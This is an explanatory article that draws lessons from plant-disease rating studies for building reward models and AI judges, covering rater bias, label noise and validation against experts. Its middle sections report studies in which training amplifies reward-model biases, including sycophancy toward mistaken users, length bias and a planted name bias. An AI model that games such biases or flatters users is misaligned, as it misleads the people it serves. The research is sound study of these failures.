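Much of the threefold difference came from how widely raters spread their scores. Suppose plant lines with one version of a gene average 30% disease and those with the other average 24%. A rater with a regression slope of 0.5 will record a difference of 3 points, and one with a slope of 1.5 will record 9.

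Both raters would still find the gene. A statistical test compares the difference between the averages with the variation among lines, and a rater who exaggerates the difference also exaggerates the variation. Random scatter does make a gene harder to find, because it adds to the variation without adding to the difference, so imprecise raters are likely to miss the small effects first.

When Poland and Nelson divided each rater's effects by the spread of that person's scores, the raters agreed more closely, but significant differences remained. Differences in how widely raters spread their scores therefore only partly explained the disagreement. Some raters may have judged certain lines differently, perhaps because of the pattern of the dead patches, but the study can't show this.

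It also can't show whose estimates were right, because nobody measured the actual severity. A breeder could use almost any of these raters to find which stretch of DNA to select, but the choice of rater could change the breeder's decision about whether a gene prevents enough disease to justify a small loss of yield.

### When a biased rater reaches the right conclusion

The wheat study in *Disease severity estimates* compared raters' estimates with measured severities. All four raters could tell treated plots from untreated ones (P ≤ 0.002), even though three raters' average estimates differed significantly from the measured averages.

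Bock, El Jarroudi and colleagues (2014) report in *A comparison of raters and disease assessment methods for estimating disease severity*, a conference abstract on the same trial, that Lin's coefficient ranged from 0 to 1 when they assessed treated and untreated plots separately. So a rater could be almost useless at telling one treated leaf from another and still see that treated plots had less disease than untreated ones, because the fungicide's effect was large enough to detect despite the errors. They warn, however, that inaccurate ratings can hide a real effect, which is more of a danger when two treatments are nearly equally effective.

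Even when everyone agrees that a fungicide works, biased raters can disagree about how well. The table shows an invented trial.

| Rater | Untreated | Treated | Difference | Reduction in disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 75% |
| Always adds 8 points | 48% | 18% | 30 points | 62.5% |
| Overestimates by half | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 75% |

A constant bias leaves the difference correct but not the percentage reduction, and a proportional bias does the opposite. If a manufacturer promised at least a 70% reduction, the rater with the constant bias would wrongly conclude that the product had failed. If a grower sprayed again whenever severity passed 12%, either biased rater's estimate would lead to an unnecessary spray.

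An item-dependent bias can also reverse a comparison. Suppose fungicide A leaves 11% of the leaf diseased in a few large spots, while fungicide B leaves 10% diseased in many small ones. Raters who give higher scores to leaves with more spots, as most did in the orchardgrass study, could conclude that A was better.

A biased rater is therefore safe to use for comparing treatments when the bias doesn't depend on the treatment, the ratings still rise with actual severity, and the real difference between treatments is large compared with the scatter in the ratings. Decisions that depend on an exact amount need accurate ratings.

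### Agreeing on what is good but not on how much it counts

Experts who rate AI outputs may similarly agree on which features make an answer good but differ on how much each one counts. The parallel with the maize study is loose, because its raters judged a single quantity and the gene effects came from later analysis. The study shows that people can agree about which effects exist and still disagree about their size, but it doesn't show that experts' priorities differ threefold.

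Suppose two experts both value accuracy and warmth, and their ratings produce these rewards:

$$r_1 = \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{warmth}$$

$$r_2 = \text{accuracy} + 1.2 \times \text{warmth}$$

A model can improve an answer by adding either one unit of accuracy or two units of warmth. The last row shows the effect of tripling every score under the first reward.

| Reward | Gain from one unit of accuracy | Gain from two units of warmth | Better choice |
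|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.8 | Accuracy |
| Second | 1.0 | 2.4 | Warmth |
| First, multiplied by three | 3.0 | 2.4 | Accuracy |

In the last row, warmth has a weight of 1.2, the same as in the second reward, but accuracy is still the better choice because its weight has tripled too. Only the ratio between the weights affects the choice. In this example, the choice changes when warmth's weight is more than half of accuracy's.

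The two experts would agree about any pair in which one answer was both warmer and more accurate. If most of the pairs they rated were like that, their agreement would look high, and the difference in how they weigh warmth against accuracy would show up only when a model had to give up some accuracy for warmth. Measuring that difference requires pairs in which one answer is warmer and the other is more accurate.

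Multiplying every score can still affect training, although it doesn't change which answer is better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that training aims for:

$$P_{\text{after}}(y) \propto P_{\text{before}}(y) \times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $y$ is an answer and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta$ is 1. Training would then make the answer with the higher reward 73% likely. If all rewards were multiplied by three, that answer would become 95% likely. The developer could cancel this effect by also multiplying $\beta$ by three, but no change to $\beta$ would turn the first expert's weights into the second's.

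### Why training seeks out a bias

When a rater compares two answers, a slight preference for longer ones matters only if the answers are otherwise close. But during training, a model generates many answers, and if length raises the score, it will learn to write longer ones.

The simplest version of this search is best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and length vary independently, each following a bell curve, and the score is

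$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{length}$$

with both measured in standard deviations. Length is then responsible for only a fifth of the variance in scores. The table shows how far the winning answer is above average.

| Answers to choose from | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 2.10 | 1.05 |

The chosen answers get both better and longer, so a developer who saw only the improvement in quality might miss the bias toward length. Training can lengthen answers more than selection does, because the model then starts from longer answers and can learn to write even longer ones.

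Random mistakes in the labels don't all push in one direction. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but 30% of the labels get swapped by accident. A will then appear to win

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$$

of the time. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will shrink the gap between the two scores from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still comes out ahead. With enough comparisons, the order can survive any rate of random swaps below 50%. In practice the data are limited, so some of the scatter remains in the reward model, and selection will favour answers that it happens to overrate.

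### Swapping labels at random

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this on 160,800 pairs of AI responses that people had already compared. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model on the results, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion. Wu tested each model on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels.

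Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, while halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. But with 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and fell to chance at 50% because the labels then contained no information.

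This broadly fits the calculation above, since the scores moved closer together well before accuracy collapsed. The steady accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because the reward model changed its preference on about 11% of pairs when 10% of labels were swapped. Many of these changes must have cancelled out, with some right choices becoming wrong and some wrong ones becoming right. Some of these changes might also occur between two models trained on identical labels, because training involves chance.

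The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped those with the largest gaps. Real raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so an experiment that swaps labels evenly across pairs may underestimate the damage.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection helped less as more labels were swapped, and with 50% swapped it was no better than picking at random. Yet every reward model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress in all cases.

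Random errors also biased scores toward longer responses. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the scores were very close together, but their order still followed length to some extent (a rank correlation of 0.39). Random label noise can therefore do harm, because a reward model may rely more on surface features when the labels carry little information about quality.

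### A shift that a reward model can absorb

Some systematic errors do very little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and a training method that learns the boundaries between levels. One test shifted labels by one level, to imitate raters who use the scale differently, and another replaced labels with random ones. In each test, the share of labels changed ranged from 25% to 100%.

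Moving the labels, even all of them, had almost no effect. The average score on a standard test of reward models stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Performance matched the original when 25% of the labels were random and gradually got worse above that, though the model still learned something useful at 50%.

The method could adjust its boundaries to make up for the shift. But if raters scored only the long answers one level too high, adjusting the boundaries for every answer wouldn't correct the error.

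### Planting a bias that raters share

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, introduced an item-dependent bias into simulated ratings and measured how far training amplified it. They signed each response in a large set with a first name that suggested a Black or white woman or man. Sixty simulated raters with varying biases then compared the responses. On average, a favoured name raised the log-odds of choosing a response by about 1. If two responses were equally good, a rater with a bias of exactly 1 would choose the one with the favoured name 73% of the time.

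Before training, the model signed with each kind of name equally often. After direct preference optimisation, it used the favoured kind 96% of the time.

The formula for the trained model shows how a 73% preference can grow like this. A bias worth $c$ points of reward multiplies the odds of a favoured answer by $e^{c/\beta}$. If $c$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the odds rise by a factor of 28, which turns an even chance into about 97%.

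Feedback in which most raters make the same mistake can have an even larger effect. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), each training question came with three answers that reflected a cognitive bias and one that didn't. Ordinary reward training led to correct answers about 1.7% of the time on one dataset and 9–10% on another. A method that varied how heavily training relied on the feedback for each question raised these rates to 67.6% and 49.2%.

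Biases like these may come from raters' working conditions, not only from their existing prejudices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, in which case a reward model would probably learn the error.

### A real bias towards agreeing with the user

The signatures were artificial, but reward models already in use have a similar problem with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score.

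Best-of-$N$ selection then had opposite effects on the two groups of questions, which an average over all the questions would have hidden. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the effect depends on how the model behaves beforehand. A model that agrees with a false belief half the time produces many answers of both kinds for training to choose between. If it almost never agrees, a small bias in the reward has little effect because there are few agreeing answers to reinforce, though strong enough training could still exploit the bias.

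The 128 answers to each question were written to specification, so they may not resemble a model's usual output. But the selection test used ordinary answers from a different model, and its results moved in the direction the scores predicted.

### Correcting a bias without creating another

To correct the bias in their experiment, Ferrara and colleagues assigned each rater a number for how much they favoured a particular feature, and estimated these numbers during training. The correction removed 81–95% of the shift towards the favoured names. On a second dataset, with 227 real raters, it removed about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary training caused, with no loss of quality in their tests.

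The ratings can show that one person favours a feature more than another does, but not how much all the raters favour it. If they all prefer responses signed with a woman's name, their choices look exactly as they would if those responses were better. Raters A and C in the five-leaf example pose the same problem, but response quality has no equivalent of measuring the leaf. The developer therefore has to decide how much of the feature is right. Keeping the original even split of names is easy to defend, but there is no obvious right length for a response.

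The method also works only for features that somebody thought to include. When the researchers corrected for only one of the two name features, the bias from the other remained in the model, along with part of the bias they had tried to correct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five features that could be worth checking in AI feedback: length, formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

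Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes. They suggest that training shifted the model toward another feature that the reward model scored highly.

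The study by Liu and colleagues showed that length penalties don't always backfire, but developers need to check more than length after applying one. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to show that the bias had gone away rather than moved elsewhere.

A developer can also test a method for finding biased labels by deliberately adding some to a dataset. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) changed 6.56% of the labels in one dataset to favour long answers, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, so the researchers knew which labels the method should find.

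### Changing the judge in a legal dataset

Changing the AI judge noticeably changed the trained model in the study by Liu and colleagues. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the judge altered very few of the preferences in a set of legal training data.

The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question using passages from a legal handbook. Sometimes the researchers removed the passage that contained the answer, and the model had to say that it didn't have enough information. An AI judge labelled the 2,400 answers, first for whether the model had tried to answer, then for whether the passages supported the answer, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. Two answers were ranked by the first of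 these four labels on which they differed. This produced 1,220 pairs with a clear preference.

Three other AI judges then labelled the same answers. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the new labels, 91.7% kept the same preference and 1.2% reversed. Most of the remaining 7% presumably became ties.

The overall figure is high mainly because most of the pairs were easy to judge. In 957 of the 1,220, one model had tried to answer and the other had declined, a difference that is hard to get wrong, and 99.8% of these pairs kept the same preference. The preference in the other 263 depended on support, correctness or completeness. Based on the published totals, about 164 of these, or 62%, kept the same preference. Few of the rest reversed, so changing the judge would mostly have removed them from the training data.

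The judges could also all make the same mistakes. They had an expert's reference answer, but no legal expert checked their labels. The researchers also didn't train a separate model on each judge's labels, so the study can't show whether the changed pairs would have affected the result.

Answer length seems to have mattered more than the choice of judge. When the right response was to decline, the preferred answers averaged about 12 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 104. When the right response was to answer, the preferred attempts were longer than the rejected refusals by almost as wide a margin. A model trained on such pairs could learn something about length instead of learning when it has enough evidence to answer.

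Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the original legal pairs raised its accuracy at choosing the better answer from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote refusals and other rejected answers to make the two answers in each pair closer in length, training raised it to 81.8%. Some of that improvement may have occurred because the test included answers rewritten in the same way. Even if all four judges had agreed on every original pair, the imbalance in length could have gone unnoticed.

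## Validating reward models and AI judges against experts

Developers usually validate a reward model or an AI judge by checking how often it agrees with experts. Plant pathologists do something similar with software that estimates disease severity in place of a person, but they can often compare its estimates with the measured diseased area instead of another person's opinion. When the reference is an opinion and that opinion is wrong, a correct estimate from the software can be scored as an error.

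### Testing software against measurements and against people

Researchers validate software by running it on leaves they didn't use to develop it and comparing the results with reference values. These values come from diseased areas traced by hand on each image or, in some studies, from an expert's visual estimate.

As with human raters, a biased reference favours software that shares the expert's bias. Random errors in the reference also limit how closely accurate software can agree with it. If the expert's estimates correlate with actual severity at 0.85, even flawless software will correlate with those estimates at only about 0.85.

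*SeptoSympto* shows how much can depend on the choice of expert. The software measures damage from Septoria leaf blotch on scanned wheat leaves, and its developers compared its measurements of dead tissue with two experts' evaluations.

| Leaves | Correlation of software with expert 1 | Correlation of software with expert 2 | Correlation between the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the training images | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
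| Durum wheat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Different growing conditions and scanners | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

On the first set of leaves, the software looks excellent beside expert 1 and mediocre beside expert 2. The three correlations give a hint about who was at fault. If the errors of the software and both experts are unrelated, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their separate correlations with actual severity. The software's own correlation with actual severity would then be about

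$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.75}{0.74}} = 0.98$$

The same calculation gives 0.96 for expert 1 and 0.77 for expert 2, so expert 2 was probably the erratic one. But software that learns from human labels can pick up human errors. If the software and expert 1 made the same mistakes, this calculation would make both look better than they were.

When a model disagrees with expert labels, sometimes the only way to tell which is wrong is to look at the leaf again. *Deep learning–based identification of visually similar foliar diseases in field-grown barley* calls its expert-guided labels a "silver standard" because lesion edges were uncertain and some diseases looked like ordinary ageing. The model reported more disease than the labels on two barley varieties. On one, it had marked plausible brown rust lesions that were missing from the labels. On the other, it had mistaken dead tissue for a different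 disease. Both counted as model errors in the test, although the labels may have been wrong in the first case.

### How people label diseased leaves for machine learning

Newer systems learn from images on which people have marked the diseased areas. *Towards high throughput in-field detection and quantification of wheat foliar diseases* (Zenkl, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these marks vary by having five people label the same ten images of wheat leaves twice.

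For dead tissue, they used intersection over union, which is the area that both people marked divided by the area that either marked. If two people each mark 10 square centimetres and 8 overlap, the result is 8/12, or 0.67, even though both would report the same severity. For the fungus's fruiting bodies, which are black dots about 0.1 mm wide, they used the F1 score. This is twice the number of matching dots divided by the total number of dots in the two sets of labels.

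The annotators averaged about 0.85 on both measures. The software's median score was 0.05 lower for dead tissue and 0.03 lower for fruiting bodies. Its overlap of 0.77 for dead tissue on the full set of test images therefore looks better than it would if people could reach 1. However, ten images are a small sample for judging how well people can do.

Annotators disagreed about the exact edges of some lesions. They also disagreed about whether to count whole patches, such as very early or late rust, or new lesions that contained fruiting bodies but weren't yet clearly dead. More careful drawing might resolve the disagreement about edges, but annotators need a rule about what counts to agree on the patches.

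A clearer rule may have helped annotators agree in *AgroGround* (Alshehhi, Han and Anwer, 2026), a benchmark in which AI models find diseases and pests in photographs and draw boxes around them. One annotator labelled all 1,478 images, and a second independently labelled 500 of them. The F1 score between their boxes was 0.755 at first. It rose to 0.789 after the researchers clarified when to box single lesions rather than the whole leaf and the second annotator redid half of the images.

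The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether the disease or pest was present, with a kappa of 0.981. But the first annotator had seen its name beforehand and didn't have to diagnose it. A plant pathologist who didn't know which names came from the benchmark could see the named disease or pest in only 81.8% of 159 sampled images. The pathologist could also have been wrong, as one person judging from photographs, but a kappa of 0.981 clearly didn't mean that 98% of the names were right.

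Raters can disagree even when they don't have to identify a disease. In *A time-resolved image-environment dataset for tatsoi growth monitoring and intelligent phytoprotection benchmarking*, two people outlined a leafy vegetable in 120 images before they discussed their labels. Their outlines overlapped by 0.84 on average, with a range of 0.73 to 0.93. Kappa was 0.77 for whether the plant had yellowed.

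How a project checks its labels affects what its agreement figures mean. Three experts in *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) agreed 99.3% of the time on whether the disease labels of 600 images were correct, but approving a suggested label is easier than naming a disease from scratch. In *PlantSeg* (2024), a second annotator corrected the first one's outlines before pathologists reviewed them. This probably improved the outlines, but it can't show how much the annotators would have differed working separately.

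*A curated dataset of 3,477 high-resolution Grapevine (Vitis vinifera) leaf images* relied on one expert for its main labels and checked their reliability on a subset. If a model learned systematic errors from that expert's labels, testing it on more labels from the same expert wouldn't reveal them.

### Does agreement between experts limit a model's accuracy?

If experts often disagree, it seems to follow that no model can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that search the web and write long reports.

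The researchers collected 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, each pair answering the same request. Three people from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, independently chose the better report in each pair. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The researchers then trained a model to write a rubric for each request, and an AI judge used the rubric to score both reports. On pairs set aside for testing, the judge gave the experts' preferred report the higher score 65.68% of the time.

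Lv and colleagues call 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that their model is close to the limit and that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

But the experts' 71.4% is how often one expert agrees with another, while the model's 65.68% is its score against the majority of three experts. A majority is usually more reliable than a single expert, so a model could match it more often than the experts match each other.

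How much more often depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose every pair has a better report and each expert independently picks it with probability $p$. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.714$$

The solution is $p = 0.827$. The majority of three is then right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.92$$

so a perfect model would match the majority on 92% of pairs.

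Suppose instead that the better report is obvious in 42.8% of pairs and the experts toss a coin for the rest. Two experts agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the others, so they again agree on 71.4% of all pairs. No model can predict a coin toss, so a model can also match the majority on at most 71.4% of pairs.

| | Each expert is right 82.7% of the time | 42.8% of pairs are clear, the rest are coin tosses |
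|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| All three experts agree | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| The best possible model matches the majority | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| A fourth expert matches the majority | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Ten experts would all agree | 15% | 43% |
| Ten experts would split 5–5 or 6–4 | 8% | 38% |

The unanimity figure can't help to choose between these explanations, because any explanation that fits the rate of agreement between two experts will also fit the unanimity figure. When three experts must each pick one of two reports, they either all agree or split two to one. In a split, one of the three pairs of experts agrees. So if $U$ is the share of report pairs on which all three experts agree, the average agreement between two experts is always $U + (1-U)/3$.

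These two explanations give the lowest and highest possible values of the limit, 71.4% and 92.1%. Suppose a share $m$ of experts would prefer the more popular of two reports. Two experts agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and a model that always picks the more popular report matches the majority of three with probability $m^3 + 3m^2(1-m)$. If $m$ is 0.7, these probabilities are 58% and 78%. The second probability is never smaller than the first, so the limit can't be below 71.4%, provided the experts judged independently.

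The model may therefore have between 6 and 26 points left to gain. It was probably still worse than an expert, because a fourth expert would match the majority between 71% and 78% of the time. The test set had only about 570 pairs, so the model's score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points.

Agreement varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. So the pairs were not all equally hard, contrary to the first explanation, but topic averages can't show for how many pairs an expert was about equally likely to choose either option. A better test would be to have seven more experts judge 100 of the pairs. If the first explanation were right, about 15 pairs would be unanimous, compared with 43 under the second. The 700 extra judgements would be about 4% of the number already collected and, at the 10 to 15 minutes per pair that Lv and colleagues recommended,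 would take 117 to 175 hours.

The experts' disagreement may also reflect different standards. Lv and colleagues deliberately set no fixed weights for usefulness, completeness and the other qualities the experts considered, though they gave an order of priority for when these conflicted. If the same experts kept siding with one another, results that look random would be partly predictable from which experts had voted.

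### How the labels were merged

Other steps besides the majority vote also affected the final labels. Lv and colleagues say they added a fourth expert when there was no majority, and discarded the pair if there still wasn't one. When three experts must each choose one of two options, there is always a majority, so this rule should never have applied unless some votes were missing.

They also sent some pairs back for new ratings, including those on which experts reported low confidence and those that failed an audit. If the 71.4% was calculated after this step, the experts may have agreed less at first. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 57.8% unanimity implies 71.9% agreement between two experts, not 71.4%. This small difference may mean that the two figures cover slightly different sets of ratings.

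The choice of reports probably lowered agreement. The researchers kept only the two best reports for each request because pairs with an obvious winner would teach the model less. This narrowed the range of quality, so the experts might have agreed much more often on a random selection of reports.

### What the agreement figures measure

The same votes can look good or bad depending on the statistic. Agreement across all the experts' choices between reports was 71.4%, but the kappa was 0.428 because it corrects for the roughly 50% agreement expected by chance.

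Medical benchmarks also commonly use kappa and similar statistics. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding mistakes in image datasets, three experts checked 400 clinical images for wrong labels. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.42, below the usual cut-off of 0.667 for reliable labels.

| Ratings | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between research reports | 57.8% | Share of pairs on which all three experts agreed |
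| The same choices | 71.4% | How often two experts agreed |
| The same choices | Kappa of 0.428 | Agreement between experts beyond what chance would produce |
| HealthBench medical answers | 22.5% | Share of cases in which physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion |
| Wrong labels in clinical images | Alpha of 0.42 | Agreement between experts beyond chance on whether a label was wrong |
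| Boxes around plant diseases and pests | F1 of 0.789 | How well two annotators' boxes matched |

These figures don't show which benchmarks are better. Unanimity is less likely when more people rate an item. The tasks also differ, since a physician who checks one criterion answers a narrower question than one who compares two whole reports.

To compare an AI judge with experts fairly, a developer can leave out one expert at a time and measure how often that expert and the AI judge each match the majority of the remaining experts. Including the expert's own vote in the majority would give the expert an unfair advantage. With three experts and 57.1% unanimity, experts would match the majority 86% of the time on average, partly because their own votes helped decide it.

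### Showing that an automated rater beats the experts

An AI judge that is better than the experts will still disagree with them. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time, the AI judge is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The judge will agree with an expert on 74% of yes-or-no questions:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

If the expert's answers are the reference, the judge will appear to be wrong on 26% of questions, when it is wrong on 10%. It agrees with an expert 74% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 68% of the time, which hints that the judge may be more accurate than they are. But a judge that had learned the experts' shared mistakes could also show this higher agreement.

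To show that an automated rater is better than experts, researchers need a criterion that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions. Jackson, Obert and colleagues (2007), in *Characterization and Mapping of Oat Crown Rust Resistance Genes*, had such a criterion in the plants' genes. Genetic differences accounted for the largest share of the variation in fungal DNA, a smaller share in image analysis, and the smallest in visual ratings.

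All three methods detected the gene with the largest effect, but measuring fungal DNA located it more precisely. Only the fungal DNA measurements detected a gene location that accounted for just 4% of the variation.

A plant's genes don't depend on how anyone rates its leaves, so a method whose scores follow the genes more closely probably has less random error. If Jackson and colleagues had treated the visual ratings as the right answer, they would have counted every difference between those ratings and the fungal DNA as an error in the DNA test.

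The comparison has limits, however. If some oat lines inherit a tendency to develop many small spots, and a rater always overestimates disease on such leaves, the genes will partly explain the rater's mistakes. Fungal DNA and diseased area are also different quantities, so the study supports using fungal DNA to look for resistance genes but not to estimate severity.

A good outside criterion can be hard to find for AI outputs. Yang and colleagues decided against using case outcomes as the criterion for legal writing because a strong brief can lose if the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic. An AI judge that predicted the winners might have learned to recognise strong cases rather than good writing.

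The test is fairly simple where suitable references exist, such as programs that a computer can run or answers with a deliberately added flaw. The developer gives the same new items to the experts and the AI judge and looks at those on which only one of them was right. Suppose the judge alone was right on 30 items and the expert alone on 12. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1% of the time.

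That would show the judge is better than this expert at finding this kind of flaw. The average of several experts might still beat it, and so might a single expert when the flaw is subtle or the right answer depends on values.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge a validation study much more easily if it reports the following.

1. Who rated the items. This includes how many people there were, their relevant experience, the instructions they received, and whether they saw a suggested label or an AI's answer first.

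2. The reference items and where their answers came from. Lv and colleagues mixed pairs with known labels into the experts' work and retrained anyone who fell below 80%. The researchers had chosen those labels themselves, so a passing score showed agreement with the researchers and not necessarily accuracy.

3. Each rater's bias and scatter on the reference items. If there are no reference items, the study should at least give the average and spread of each person's scores.

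4. Repeat ratings. The study should say how many items people rated twice, how long they waited and how often they changed their minds. Zenkl and colleagues could compare annotators with themselves as well as with one another because everyone labelled the ten images twice.

5. Agreement for each type of item, with the name of the statistic and the number of raters per item. An overall figure can hide poor agreement on a small but dangerous topic such as suicide.

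6. The rule for merging ratings. This should cover ties, discarded items and second rounds of rating, with agreement figures from before anyone changed or removed a label. Publishing the separate ratings would let other people try a different rule.

7. The main results under each rater's labels. Alshehhi and colleagues scored their models again using the second annotator's boxes. No model's F1 score changed by more than 0.03, and ten of eleven comparisons between models still favoured the same one. *CleanPatrick* removed one expert at a time instead, and the new labels agreed closely with the originals, with a kappa of 0.87 to 0.95. That is a weaker test, because two of the three original experts were still deciding the labels each time.
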